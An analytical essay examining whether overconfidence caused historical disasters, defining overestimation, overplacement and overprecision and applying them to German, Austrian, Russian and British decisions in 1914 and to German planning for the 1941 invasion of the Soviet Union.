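# Did overconfidence cause major historical disasters? From the First World War to the 2008 financial crisis

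## What overconfidence is, and what it takes to blame it for a disaster

Overconfidence is the belief that one's abilities, prospects or judgements are better than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have measured it since the 1960s, often by asking people how sure they are of their answers to quiz questions, and writers on war and finance have since applied the idea well outside the laboratory. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), by the political scientists Johnson and Fowler, lists disasters for which overconfidence "has been blamed throughout history": the First World War, the Vietnam War, the war in Iraq, the financial crisis of 2008, and poor preparation for Hurricane Katrina and for climate change.

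Johnson and Fowler report this blame but do not test it. They cite earlier works, including Barbara Tuchman's *The March of Folly* and Johnson's own book on overconfidence and war, then turn to their main subject, a mathematical model of how natural selection could favour inflated beliefs. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), give a similar list: wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. The psychologist Scott Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, adds Pearl Harbor and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The blame may well be deserved in some of these cases. But if most people are overconfident, overconfident people will be involved in the run-up to almost any event, and their presence does not show that their overconfidence caused it.

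### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy showed that researchers had been using the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) treats this division as standard.

Overestimation means rating one's own performance, power or chance of success too high. A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right, and got three, has overestimated his score. A familiar historical example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, when about 1,500 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. A month earlier, American planners had estimated in *Anti-Castro Resistance in Cuba* (1961), now in the National Archives, that 25% of Cubans would actively support such a force and at most 20% would oppose it. No uprising followed, and Military Machine's *Bay of Pigs Invasion 65th Anniversary*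 gives the toll after 72 hours as 114 exiles dead and 1,189 in custody. The 25% estimate looks far too high, but the landing didn't strictly test it, because the planners had applied it to a force "successful in securing a lodgement on Cuban soil", and the exiles lost theirs within three days.

Overplacement means wrongly believing that one is better than others, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. In war the comparison is with the enemy. On the eve of Russia's war with Japan in 1904, the Russian interior minister, Vyacheslav Plehve, is said to have wished for "a quick and victorious war" to unify the country. Only someone who took Russian superiority for granted could have said this, and Japan won. The attribution is doubtful, because the political scientist Robert Jervis, in *War and Misperception* (1988), reports the remark only as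 something Plehve reputedly said.

Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are right, and so considering too narrow a range of outcomes. A person can also be too sure of failing. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from company executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the market's return, but the return fell inside them 36% of the time. Professional economists do badly too. The Irish Times reported in *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) that, across 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 in a long-running survey, economists were on average 53% confident and right 23% of the time. However, economists writing for Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, studied the same survey and found that forecasters misjudged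 their uncertainty when looking more than a year ahead but judged it about right over shorter periods.

The distinctions matter because the three errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy had people take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each and estimate both their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, people got 0.71 questions right on average and thought they had got 1.50, but wrongly believed they had done worse than the other person. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their scores and overrated themselves relative to others. Only overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. People were about 90% confident in ranges that contained the true score 73% of the time.

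Moore and Healy explain the first two patterns without assuming that people are vain. Suppose a woman expects to get five questions right, takes a very hard quiz, and feels afterward that she got one. She knows that feeling is unreliable, so she sensibly guesses between one and five, which is too high. She knows even less about the other participant, so her guess about his score stays closer to five, and she concludes that he beat her. An observer with the answer sheet would say she overestimated her own score, even though she reasoned sensibly from poor information.

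Evidence of one kind of overconfidence therefore cannot stand in for evidence of another. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, gives the example of drivers who think themselves better than average, which is no evidence that a chief executive overestimated the gains from a merger. He adds that stories that blame overconfidence rarely rest on any assessment of confidence made before the failure. *Individual Differences in Overconfidence*, however, found that the three kinds share a common core that is stable over time, so people who show one tend somewhat to show the others. Both findings can hold, because one compares tasks and the other compares people. A biographer may reasonably look for signs that someone was generally overconfident, but still has to establish what that person believed about the decision at hand.

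Writers on war also use a related term, positive illusions. In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), the psychologists Taylor and Brown applied it to three habits of normal thought: an inflated view of one's own qualities, an exaggerated sense of control over events, and unrealistic optimism about the future. In some of the experiments they review, people acted as if they had more control over dice when they threw the dice themselves. Johnson and Fowler describe unrealistic optimism as a belief that one is invulnerable to risk. Nobody can check a belief about the future in advance, so researchers look for this optimism in groups. If most people in a group think their prospects are better than most other members' prospects, some of them must be wrong.

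Dean Acheson's misjudgment of China during the Korean War is close to a historical example. As American troops moved towards the Chinese border in 1950, Acheson, the American secretary of state, said that China would not intervene to defend itself because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them, but China did intervene. Jervis explains that statesmen make such errors because they want to think well of themselves, which keeps them from seeing how threatening they look to others.

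### Calibration, and why one failure proves little

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If someone is 90% confident in each of 100 claims and 90 prove true, that person is perfectly calibrated at that level. If only 70 prove true, the person is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Confidence and accuracy have to be compared at each level, because averages can hide errors. Plous imagines someone who is 60% sure of half their answers and 100% sure of the rest, and who gets 80% of each half right. This person's average confidence equals their average accuracy, but they are underconfident by 20 points on the first half and overconfident by 20 points on the second.

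Some people do well on this test. Plous reports that American weather forecasters, who learn every day whether it rained, are almost perfectly calibrated about rain, while doctors diagnosing pneumonia were far too sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that national security officials were also overconfident. In a survey of nearly 2,000 of them, statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. They were answering a questionnaire quickly, though, and officials presumably take more care with decisions about war.

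A single failed claim doesn't show that the person who made it was overconfident. A perfectly calibrated person who says "90%" will be wrong one time in ten, and this may have been the time. Jervis makes this point about statesmen. The 2025 survey gives the example of a general who thinks he has a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses it. He may have judged badly or been unlucky.

A single failure is reason to suspect overconfidence, but it falls well short of proving it. The well-calibrated person fails on 10% of such claims and the overconfident person in the example on 30%, so a failure is three times as likely to come from the overconfident one. A historian who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of overconfidence at 75%, and one who started at 20% should move to about 43%. If all 100 claims are available and 30 failed, the same calculation, starting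 from even odds, gives odds of more than four million to one in favor of overconfidence, provided the claims are independent of each other. The number of risks a government takes also matters. A cabinet that makes ten unrelated decisions, each with a fully justified 90% chance of success, has a 65% chance of at least one failure.

Historians of a war or a crash seldom have enough of a leader's forecasts to check whether the ones given a 90% chance came true 90% of the time. Often they don't even have a percentage, because leaders and their advisers prefer words to numbers. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes an American intelligence estimate of March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent, who had helped to write it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a senior reader at the State Department took the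 phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ran from 20% to 80%. Ten years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, judged that the plan to invade Cuba had a "fair" chance of ultimate success, in an evaluation that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces, and that forecast is also too vague to score.

### What people mistake for overconfidence

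A decision that ends in disaster may look overconfident even though something else explains it. The decision makers may have knowingly taken a gamble, bluffed in public, lacked information, been paid to take risks, or had bad luck.

While Plehve supposedly looked forward to a quick victory in 1904, the Japanese army put its own chance of winning at fifty-fifty and the navy expected to lose half its forces, according to a history that Jervis quotes. Japan attacked because its position was getting worse. Jervis argues that a state can rationally fight at poor odds if victory would bring large gains and defeat would be little worse than giving way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving way scores −50, defeat −60 and victory +40. With a one-in-five chance of victory, fighting scores −40 on average, which is still better than giving way. A government that fights at such odds will usually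 lose, and an observer who knows only that it attacked and lost could easily blame overconfidence.

Overconfident people deceive themselves, whereas bluffers try to deceive others. Johnson and Fowler carefully distinguish the two, and nobody bluffs in their model. They are much harder to tell apart in the historical record, because leaders talk up their chances to frighten an enemy, reassure a parliament or keep their own staff at work. Plous asks whether NASA truly was so sure of its shuttle before the Challenger accident or merely needed to appear so.

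People who lack information will hold wrong beliefs, but that doesn't prove they are overconfident. They are overconfident only if they claim more certainty than their information supports. For example, someone who knows nothing about the subject of a true-or-false quiz, and gives every statement a 50% chance of being true, is perfectly calibrated if half the statements are true.

Pay can lead people to make reckless choices even when their beliefs are accurate. Suppose a trader keeps a tenth of any profit, bears none of the losses, and can place an even-odds bet that will either make the firm $10 million or lose it $15 million. After paying the trader's share, the firm loses $3 million on average, while the trader gains $500,000. The trader can know all this and still place the bet. Pay may also bias the trader's beliefs, since people find it easy to believe what profits them. If the trader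 sincerely overrates the bet for that reason, overconfidence and incentives are both part of the explanation.

### The four questions

To separate overconfidence from its rivals, one can put the same four questions to every case:

1. What did the decision makers believe?
2. Did the evidence available at the time warrant that belief?
3. Would a better-judged belief have changed the decision?
4. What else could explain the decision?

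Private papers such as diaries, letters and minutes of closed meetings are better evidence of what people believed than speeches are. The best evidence is a probability that someone wrote down before the event. What people do with their own money is also good evidence. In an experiment that Plous describes, 39 of 42 people agreed to bet on answers they had rated at least 50 to 1 likely to be right, which suggests that they believed their ratings. Even full archives leave two problems. Jervis notes that some leaders have no settled view and form one afterwards to fit what they have already done. People within a government can also hold different views. The planners of the Cuban landing wrote down their 25%, while President Kennedy worried that the plan might not work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion*.

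Whether a belief was warranted depends on the reasoning behind it and the facts available at the time, and the outcome is a poor guide to either. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right and most of the military officials were wrong, but Jervis doubts that Vansittart had better evidence or better arguments than they did. Vansittart explained that he "knew the Germans better".

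Dissenting advice helps here because it shows what insiders could see at the time. The Joint Chiefs, for example, warned that judgements of the Cuban exiles' fighting ability relied on second- and third-hand reports, and asked for an independent evaluation. But most large decisions have a dissenter. The forecasts of outsiders, who had much the same facts and no stake in the plan, are a stronger benchmark, especially when there are many of them and they agree.

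A belief can be mistaken and unwarranted and still have made no difference. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him earlier and on better terms, but there would still have been a war. He concedes that questions about what would have happened never have conclusive answers. But it helps to know whether more pessimistic colleagues recommended the same course, whether the leaders pressed on when their own estimates fell, and whether anyone recorded the odds at which they would have stopped.

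Overconfidence may itself result from the pressures that led to a disaster. Jervis suggests that leaders who see no hope in diplomacy and expect their military position to decline may talk themselves into believing in a quick victory because the alternative is unbearable. The predicament that drives them to war then also produces some of their optimism. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) raises the similar possibility that when a government exaggerates an enemy's hostility and strikes first, the crisis produced both the exaggeration and the attack. The most useful evidence comes from comparing people who faced the same pressures with different levels of confidence. If those with more sober expectations made the same choice, the pressures explain more than the confidence does.

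## The First World War: did the leaders of 1914 expect a short and easy war?

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. The Austrians blamed Serbia and asked their ally Germany for backing. On 5 and 6 July the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support Austria whatever it did. Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. On 29 July Russia, which backed Serbia, ordered part of its army to mobilize, which meant calling up reservists and moving troops to the frontiers. It extended the order to the whole army the next day. Germany mobilized on 1 August, declared war on Russia the same day and on France on 3 August, and invaded Belgium on 4 August to reach France from the north. Britain then declared war on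 Germany. The war lasted more than four years, and on an average day more than 6,000 soldiers died, according to *Myths of the Great War*, by the economist Harrison (2014).

The leaders of 1914 could have been overconfident about four things: how long a war would last, whether they would win it, whether Austria could fight Serbia without drawing in the great powers, and whether Britain would stay out. A leader could be right about one and wrong about another, for example by correctly expecting a long war but wrongly expecting to win it. Historians have argued most about how long leaders expected the war to last.

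### The short-war illusion

The historian Lancelot Farrar popularized the phrase "short-war illusion" in the 1970s, first in an article and then in a book on German policy, *The Short-War Illusion* (1973). In the late 1950s, Bernadotte Schmitt had already written that people in 1914 widely expected a brief struggle, and that few took Lord Kitchener, soon to be British war secretary, very seriously when he predicted at least three years of war. By the 1980s, most historians accepted that the leaders of 1914 had wrongly expected a short war, according to Morgan-Owen's *Imagined War* (2025).

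In *The Cult of the Offensive*, the political scientist Van Evera (1984) argued that European officers and politicians expected a short war because they had come to believe that attackers win wars, and win them quickly. Jack Snyder, another political scientist, published a book on the same offensive doctrines that year. Machine guns, repeating rifles, barbed wire and railways had in fact made defence much stronger. Wars from the American Civil War to Russia's war with Japan had already shown this, but many officers explained the evidence away. A British general, R.C.B. Haking, argued that the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens".

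The French general Ferdinand Foch used a calculation to argue that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. Foch's subtraction is correct, but the ratio of bullets is still two to one. He also left out that the attackers have to cross open ground while the defenders shoot from behind cover, so an extra bullet from the defenders does more harm than one from the attackers.

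Germany's war plan depended on a fast attack. General Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff, which planned Germany's wars, wrote it up in December 1905. Most of the army would sweep through Belgium and the Netherlands and destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization. It would then turn east to fight Russia. 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* notes that the planners never worked out the eastern half. Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, changed the plan but kept its basic idea, and in 1913 he dropped the alternative plan to send the main force east. After that, Germany could not fight Russia without first attacking France. The historian Terence Zuber later argued that no "Schlieffen Plan" had ever existed, but many other historians disagreed.

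Van Evera argues that the cult of the offensive helped cause the war as well as shape its battles. If attack is easy, a small head start can decide a war, so each side hurries to mobilize first. On 29 July General Joseph Joffre, the French commander, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. An enemy's new divisions and railways also look more dangerous if attack is easy, so fighting now may seem better than fighting in three years. Without the belief that attack was easy, Van Evera argues, Europe would soon have forgotten Austria's quarrel with Serbia.

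Some of his quotations are poor evidence of what people privately believed. The Kaiser, for example, was addressing departing troops when he promised they would be home "before the leaves have fallen from the trees". A better source is the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, who reported during the crisis that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks.

The cult of the offensive was also not quite overconfidence, because people who think attackers usually win will overrate the enemy's attack as well as their own. Bethmann wondered whether it was worth planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years.

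### How long did they think the war would last?

The German historian Förster treated the short-war illusion as a myth in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (1995), and Holger Herwig argued similarly in 2002. Much of their evidence comes from what German staff officers wrote before the war. When Moltke revised the war plans in 1905 and 1906, he described one possible result as a "long and protracted struggle" that would leave Germany exhausted even if it won. Harrison, who takes these words from Herwig, adds that Schlieffen's own staff had warned that the quick victory might turn into a slow and bloody crawl. Two leading German military writers, Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, also expected a long war.

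Such warnings are easy to write, and planners are supposed to consider bad outcomes. Moltke's decision about the Netherlands is stronger evidence, because it made his invasion harder. Schlieffen had meant to march through the Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke chose to respect Dutch neutrality so that Germany could keep importing goods through Dutch ports if the British navy blockaded German ones. He called this trade route a "wind pipe", as the historian Annika Mombauer has pointed out. His decision squeezed the invading armies into a narrower corridor, so he had to plan a surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège at the start of the war. He would have had little reason to accept these difficulties if he had been sure of beating France in forty days and ending the war soon afterwards.

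Moltke had not changed his mind when war broke out. According to *Kriegsursachen und Kriegsausbruch 1914* (2020), which follows Mombauer and Förster on this point, he knew only that the war he was starting in the west on 1 August would not end in a German victory by Christmas.

British leaders spent as if the war might last for years. Kitchener set out to raise a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915, and other politicians hardly objected. In mid-August Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, proposed new destroyers and submarines. The earliest that shipyards could start some of the ships the navy ordered was between September and December, and those ships would not enter service before mid-1915. The navy also requisitioned millions of tons of merchant shipping.

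Morgan-Owen concludes from these measures that British leaders assumed a long war. The new ships and regiments would have been useless in a war of three or four months, but a government might order destroyers because it thinks a long war merely possible. Britain also took these steps after entering the war, so they are weaker evidence of what ministers believed when they decided to fight.

French intentions are harder to establish, because Joffre refused to explain his strategy. Morgan-Owen argues that Joffre attacked in August 1914 to tie down German troops while the Russians advanced, and did not expect the first battles to settle the war. However, Morgan-Owen also reports that some people in France and Russia thought that if Britain joined in, it could finish the war within four months by cutting off Germany's overseas trade.

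The phrase "over by Christmas" is poor evidence of what any government believed. Morgan-Owen, drawing on research by Stuart Hallifax, traces it to the British recruiting campaign of 1914, when people used it to criticize men who had not yet enlisted. Some new recruits did fear that the war would end before they finished their training.

Morgan-Owen finds no consensus on a short war among military or political leaders on any side. Lieber, in *The New History of World War I*, goes further, arguing that German leaders knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. That claim is too strong if it means all German leaders, because the Prussian War Ministry, which controlled the army's equipment and supplies, expected a short war. Its officials reasoned that modern economies were so delicate that whichever side lost the early battles would give up.

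Moltke's fears also may not have reached Bethmann, the chancellor, who had to make the decision. Civilians made the final decisions for war in Germany, Britain and France, and Bethmann had spoken of the coming war as a "brief storm". Jarausch (2012) reports in *The Illusion of Limited War* that Bethmann's assistant, Kurt Riezler, complained in his diary that the chancellor had no talent for getting information out of the military. It is possible that Bethmann expected a short war and Moltke did not.

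### Did they expect to win?

Harrison uses "rational pessimism" to explain why Moltke wanted to start a war that he feared would be long. He argues that the leaders in Berlin and Vienna did not expect victory, but thought their prospects were even worse if they stayed at peace. As the war began, the Austrian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, told his mistress that it would be "a hopeless struggle", but that such an ancient monarchy could not perish ingloriously.

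The Germans feared Russia above all. In 1913 and 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% over four years, and it was building railways in Poland that would help it mobilize. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Germany would have little prospect of victory. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, recalled after the war that Moltke had asked him in May 1914 to provoke a war soon, arguing that Germany was still a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years. Jagow's memory may be wrong, but he wrote something similar at the time. On 18 July 1914 he told one of his ambassadors that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a conflict if one arose.

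To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose the German government values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and lasting peace at 70. It thinks it has a 45% chance of winning a war now but would have only a 20% chance in three years. It also thinks that if it waits, there is a 70% chance that war will come anyway.

A war now is then worth 0.45 × 100 = 45. The later war would be worth 0.20 × 100 = 20. Waiting brings that war with a probability of 70% and lasting peace with a probability of 30%, so it is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 35. The government attacks now, even though it thinks it will probably lose and would much prefer lasting peace. (Japanese leaders reasoned in a similar way in 1941.)

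The answer is sensitive to the government's beliefs. Each row below the first changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| What the government believes | Value of war now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original beliefs | 45 | 35 | War now |
| The chance of a later war is 30%, not 70% | 45 | 55 | Waiting |
| The chance of winning now is 30%, not 45% | 30 | 35 | Waiting |
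| Victory is worth 60, not 100, because a long war ruins the winner too | 27 | 29.4 | Waiting |

A pessimistic government can therefore still be overconfident. If the evidence warranted only a 30% chance of winning, a government that put its chance at 45% would start a war it should have avoided, even though it expected to lose. The war's length also matters, because a long war makes victory worth less.

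The belief that war would come anyway had the largest effect on the German calculation. In December 1912, Moltke told the Kaiser's "war council" that he thought war was unavoidable. If he was certain of this, waiting was worth only 20 in the example, so even a 30% chance of winning was a reason to attack now.

But he had little reason to be certain. In 1910 Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who then ran the German Foreign Office, privately admitted that if Germany did not bring about a war, nobody else would. The banker Max Warburg told the Kaiser that Germany grew stronger with every year of peace. Harrison adds that both Germans and Russians overstated Russia's existing advantage over Germany. Rating an enemy too high is the opposite of overplacement. The more likely error in Berlin was overprecision, because Moltke and others were too sure that the future would be grim.

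Harrison probably makes the Germans sound gloomier about the war itself than they were. Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, said that even if Germany went under it had been beautiful, but he said this as the fighting started and was hardly estimating the odds. Jarausch writes that the General Staff had promised Bethmann a good chance of winning a war against France and Russia. Bethmann later recalled the generals making a slightly weaker claim, that war was still possible "without defeat" but would not be in two years.

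Harrison defines over-optimism as rival powers' estimates of their chances of winning adding up to more than 100%. He finds little sign of it in Berlin or Vienna, but thinks there may have been some in St Petersburg. There was some in Paris too. According to Van Evera, French staff officers thought in 1912 that if a quarrel in the Balkans grew into a wider war, Germany would be "at the mercy of the Entente", the grouping of France, Russia and Britain. The German General Staff was also confident, which suggests that the two sides' estimates did add up to more than 100%. However, Van Evera and Harrison cite no actual percentages, and the two staffs were picturing different wars, because the French counted on Britain's support.

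### Did the planners overrate their plan?

Germany's preparations suggest that its planners did not expect a long war. Some officials studied how to feed the population during a blockade, but Germany had no adequate plan for its wartime economy. The army and navy had no joint plan, and coordination with Austria was poor. Förster and Herwig may be right that German officers feared a long war, but one would then expect the officers to have prepared for it.

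This was partly because Moltke did not control supplies. He wanted to build up larger stocks, but the War Ministry blocked him. Only the emperor had authority over all of the army, the navy and the civilian government, and according to 1914-1918-Online the task completely overwhelmed him.

The officers may also have thought that Germany would lose a long war however well it prepared, because its enemies had more people and greater economic resources. If so, it made sense to put everything into a quick victory, even an unlikely one, since stockpiling more supplies would only postpone defeat. Planners who reasoned this way were gambling, but they were not necessarily overconfident.

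Förster suggests a less flattering motive. German officers owed their high social standing to their claim that they could win wars, so they could not easily admit that they no longer knew how. An officer in this position might hide his doubts from the government, or he might persuade himself that the plan would work. Only the second would be overconfidence, and specifically a motivated belief, held sincerely but partly because it is convenient.

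The planners may still have misjudged the chance of a quick victory. Schlieffen had designed his plan in 1905, when defeat by Japan and a revolution had crippled the Russian army. By about 1910 German intelligence knew that Russia could mobilize faster than before, which left less time to beat France. Moltke was greatly alarmed, but he still pressed for an early war. He had also moved eight newly formed divisions to defend Alsace-Lorraine.

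The German offensive failed at the Battle of the Marne, about six weeks after war broke out. The army had too few divisions, its commanders communicated badly and its men were exhausted. The failure alone is weak evidence that the plan had been a bad bet. The news about Russian mobilization is better evidence, because the planners had it four years before the war and it undermined one of their main assumptions.

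The General Staff probably overrated its chance of a quick victory while fearing what would follow if it failed. But the planners do not seem to have written down the odds they gave themselves, so we cannot tell how much they overrated them. A more realistic estimate might not have stopped Moltke, because he was so sure that war was coming.

### Could Austria fight Serbia alone?

In early July Bethmann hoped that Germany might not have to fight at all. Jarausch reconstructs his thinking from Riezler's diary, a source that historians dispute. By this account Bethmann saw three possible results of backing Austria. He preferred a local war in which Austria defeated Serbia while the other powers stood aside. He was also ready to risk a war against Russia and France, but he thought a world war in which Britain joined them was unacceptable.

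Bethmann told Riezler that an attack on Serbia could lead to world war, and Jarausch says he thought a war with Russia and France as likely as a local one. If so, he knew he was gambling when he backed Austria. Some around him were more confident. On 5 July Hans von Plessen, one of the Kaiser's generals, wrote in his diary that the prevailing opinion in the Kaiser's circle was that Russia would not intervene. Bethmann himself sounded surer a few days later, when he told his deputy that he believed the conflict could be kept local.

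The Germans had good reason to expect Russia to fight. In December 1912 Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, warned the German ambassador that Russia would take up arms if Austria attacked Serbia. Russia had given way over Austria's annexation of Bosnia in 1909, he said, and could not accept a second humiliation. Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014) describes how the Kaiser responded by calling a meeting of his generals and admirals, who decided to withdraw the support Germany had promised Austria. Germany gave that support anyway nineteen months later, when the Russian army was stronger.

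The fear of a catastrophic war may have made risking one look safer. The banker Ivan Bloch and the journalist Norman Angell, both widely discussed, had argued that a great war would be ruinous and that nobody could really win one. According to *And though this world, with devils filled, should threaten to undo us*, many people concluded that such a war was unlikely. Statesmen on each side who thought this way could expect the other side to back down.

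Bethmann's best argument for a local war was that if Austria crushed Serbia within days, Russia might protest and then accept the result. Riezler wrote of "a rapid fait accompli" followed by friendliness towards the Entente. But the Austrians waited more than two weeks after receiving the German promise to deliver their ultimatum. They had to win over the Hungarian prime minister, and they wanted to bring in the harvest first. Riezler complained that they seemed to need an eternity to mobilize.

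Morgan-Owen thinks a faster attack might have ended differently, and notes that even Grey briefly found a local war acceptable in mid-July. The hope for a local war was therefore reasonable in the first week of July, but became much less so as the weeks passed. The Germans kept their policy even though the condition it depended on had failed. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer, who held Germany chiefly responsible for the war, are more doubtful that the hope was real. If they are right that German leaders wanted a larger war, talk of a local one was partly a bluff.

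Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, mistakenly thought that Russia could mobilize its whole army without Germany finding out at once. On the morning of mobilization, the German ambassador walked into the Russian foreign ministry, to general amazement, with one of the red posters that called up the reservists. Luigi Albertini, a historian of the war's origins, thought that Sazonov's mistake made him more willing to order general mobilization. Van Evera doubts that it changed the outcome, because Germany had apparently decided to attack as soon as it learned of the partial mobilization, which Russia had announced openly.

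### Would Britain stay out?

Bethmann was prepared to risk a war with Russia and France, so knowing that Russia would fight might not have stopped him, but knowing that Britain would probably would have. On 23 July he told the Kaiser that Britain was unlikely to enter the war immediately. Three days later Jagow declared that "we are sure of England's neutrality".

Neither Bethmann nor Jagow had grounds to be sure that Britain would stay neutral. In early June Bethmann had told the Bavarian envoy that Britain would join Germany's enemies if war came, even if Germany did nothing to provoke it. By late July he was more hopeful, although Britain had not promised to stay out. The two men may have come to expect British neutrality because their policy depended on it.

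In the German leaders' defence, British ministers had not made up their minds. For most of July the cabinet was preoccupied with the danger of civil war in Ireland, and Grey did not clearly threaten Germany until the crisis was out of control. According to Van Evera, Bethmann also did not know of the German army's secret plan to seize Liège, so he could not know how quickly the army would give Britain a reason to fight. The evidence warranted real doubt about what Britain would do, so Jagow's certainty was overprecision.

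Of the four beliefs, the belief that Britain would stay neutral is the most likely to have affected what Germany did. After 29 July, once Bethmann's government realized that Britain would probably not stay neutral, it tried to calm the crisis it had helped create. But the General Staff had included Britain in its planning since 1905, and the news did not make Moltke more cautious. On 30 July he urged the Austrians to mobilize against Russia and warned them that every hour of delay made things worse.

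## Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941

On 22 June 1941 about three million German soldiers and half a million allied troops invaded the Soviet Union in Operation Barbarossa, despite the non-aggression pact Adolf Hitler had made with Stalin in August 1939. Germany was still at war with Britain, but in December 1940 Hitler had told his armed forces to prepare to "crush Soviet Russia in a lightning campaign" without waiting for that war to end. His generals had far fewer doubts than their predecessors in 1914, some of whom had feared a long war. By early December 1941 the Germans were close to Moscow but could go no further. The Red Army then drove them back, and the war in the east lasted until Germany surrendered in May 1945.

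General Franz Halder, chief of the army's General Staff, oversaw its planning and kept a diary. On 3 July he wrote that Germany had probably won the campaign already, "inside of fourteen days", though he expected many more weeks of fighting. On 11 August he wrote that "we have underestimated the Russian colossus". The Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions, each of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 men, and had already counted 360. Megargee quotes both entries in *Rejecting Catastrophe* but warns that Halder edited the diary heavily after the war. Halder is unlikely to have added the July entry later, because it made him look foolish. The figure of 200 divisions in the August entry matches a German intelligence estimate from June.

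### Weeks, divisions and miles

General Erich Marcks, who wrote the army's first full plan in August 1940, expected the campaign to take 9 to 17 weeks. At a meeting in mid-December 1940, the chiefs of staff of the armies and army groups concluded that it would take no more than 8 to 10. Both forecasts appear in the US Department of the Army's *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955), which George Blau wrote from German records and accounts by Halder and other generals. Megargee gives the generals' estimate as 11 to 14 weeks, including a three-week pause to resupply. The invasion began on 22 June 1941, so the campaign should have ended by the end of August according to the chiefs of staff, and by 19 October according to Marcks's longest estimate. The Germans were still attacking in early December 1941, in the 24th week.

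In June 1941 German intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 203½ divisions. Lytton (2012), in a thesis on British aid to the Soviet Union, puts the true number that spring at 303. By 1 August the Soviets had raised another 144 and lost 46, which left them with 401. About half of the gap between the German estimate and the August total existed before the invasion, and the rest came from how quickly the Soviets raised new divisions.

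The Germans also overestimated the number of Soviet units near the frontier, by 30 to 50% according to Megargee, and this partly hid their first error. They planned to trap the Red Army west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers, before it could retreat into the interior. Because fewer units were there than they thought, even a perfect encirclement would have left much of the Red Army untouched.

They had little way of knowing what lay further east. German radio stations could pick up Soviet signals only from the western borderlands, and Soviet protests limited reconnaissance flights. Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa* quotes a German intelligence report that contained only guesses about who led the Soviet armed forces. Halder nevertheless wrote on 3 July that he did not doubt that the army would meet only "partial forces" beyond the two rivers. He was treating the lack of reports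 of larger forces as evidence that there were none.

Supply was a third limit on the German advance. Marcks expected the army to advance up to about 370 miles in the first two phases of the campaign. If the Red Army was still resisting after that, the Germans would have to wait for supplies before going on to Moscow. Their objectives lay 600 to 900 miles from the start line. Soviet railway tracks were wider than German ones and, according to the Royal Australian Air Force, slow to convert, so trucks had to carry much of the load.

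Trucks deliver less as an army advances. If a truck drives the same distance every day, it makes half as many deliveries when the front is twice as far away. The German army also lost the use of 25 to 30% of its transport vehicles in the first month. A fleet that has lost 30% of its trucks and must drive twice as far can deliver only 35% as much. By late July the German armies were complaining of fuel and ammunition shortages.

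### The warnings inside Germany

General Ernst Köstring, the German military attaché in Moscow, told Marcks that capturing the city would not decide the war, because the Soviet Union had vast industrial resources beyond the Urals. Marcks conceded that the Soviets might set up a government in Asia and continue the war indefinitely, though he thought they could no longer fight major battles.

Halder's deputy, General Friedrich Paulus, tested the army's plan in a war game that reached its last stage on 7 December 1940. The players found that the German forces would hardly be strong enough to cover the widening front if the Red Army could keep fighting. Paulus reported this to Halder, but a week later the chiefs of staff settled on their estimate of 8 to 10 weeks for the campaign.

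General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic office, reported that the invasion would improve Germany's supplies of food and raw materials in the first months only if the Germans solved the transport problem, stopped the Soviets from destroying their stocks and captured the Caucasus oil region intact. If the war went on, they would also need the local population to stay and cooperate. Hitler recognized the report's value, according to the Department of the Army, but made no basic change to his plans.

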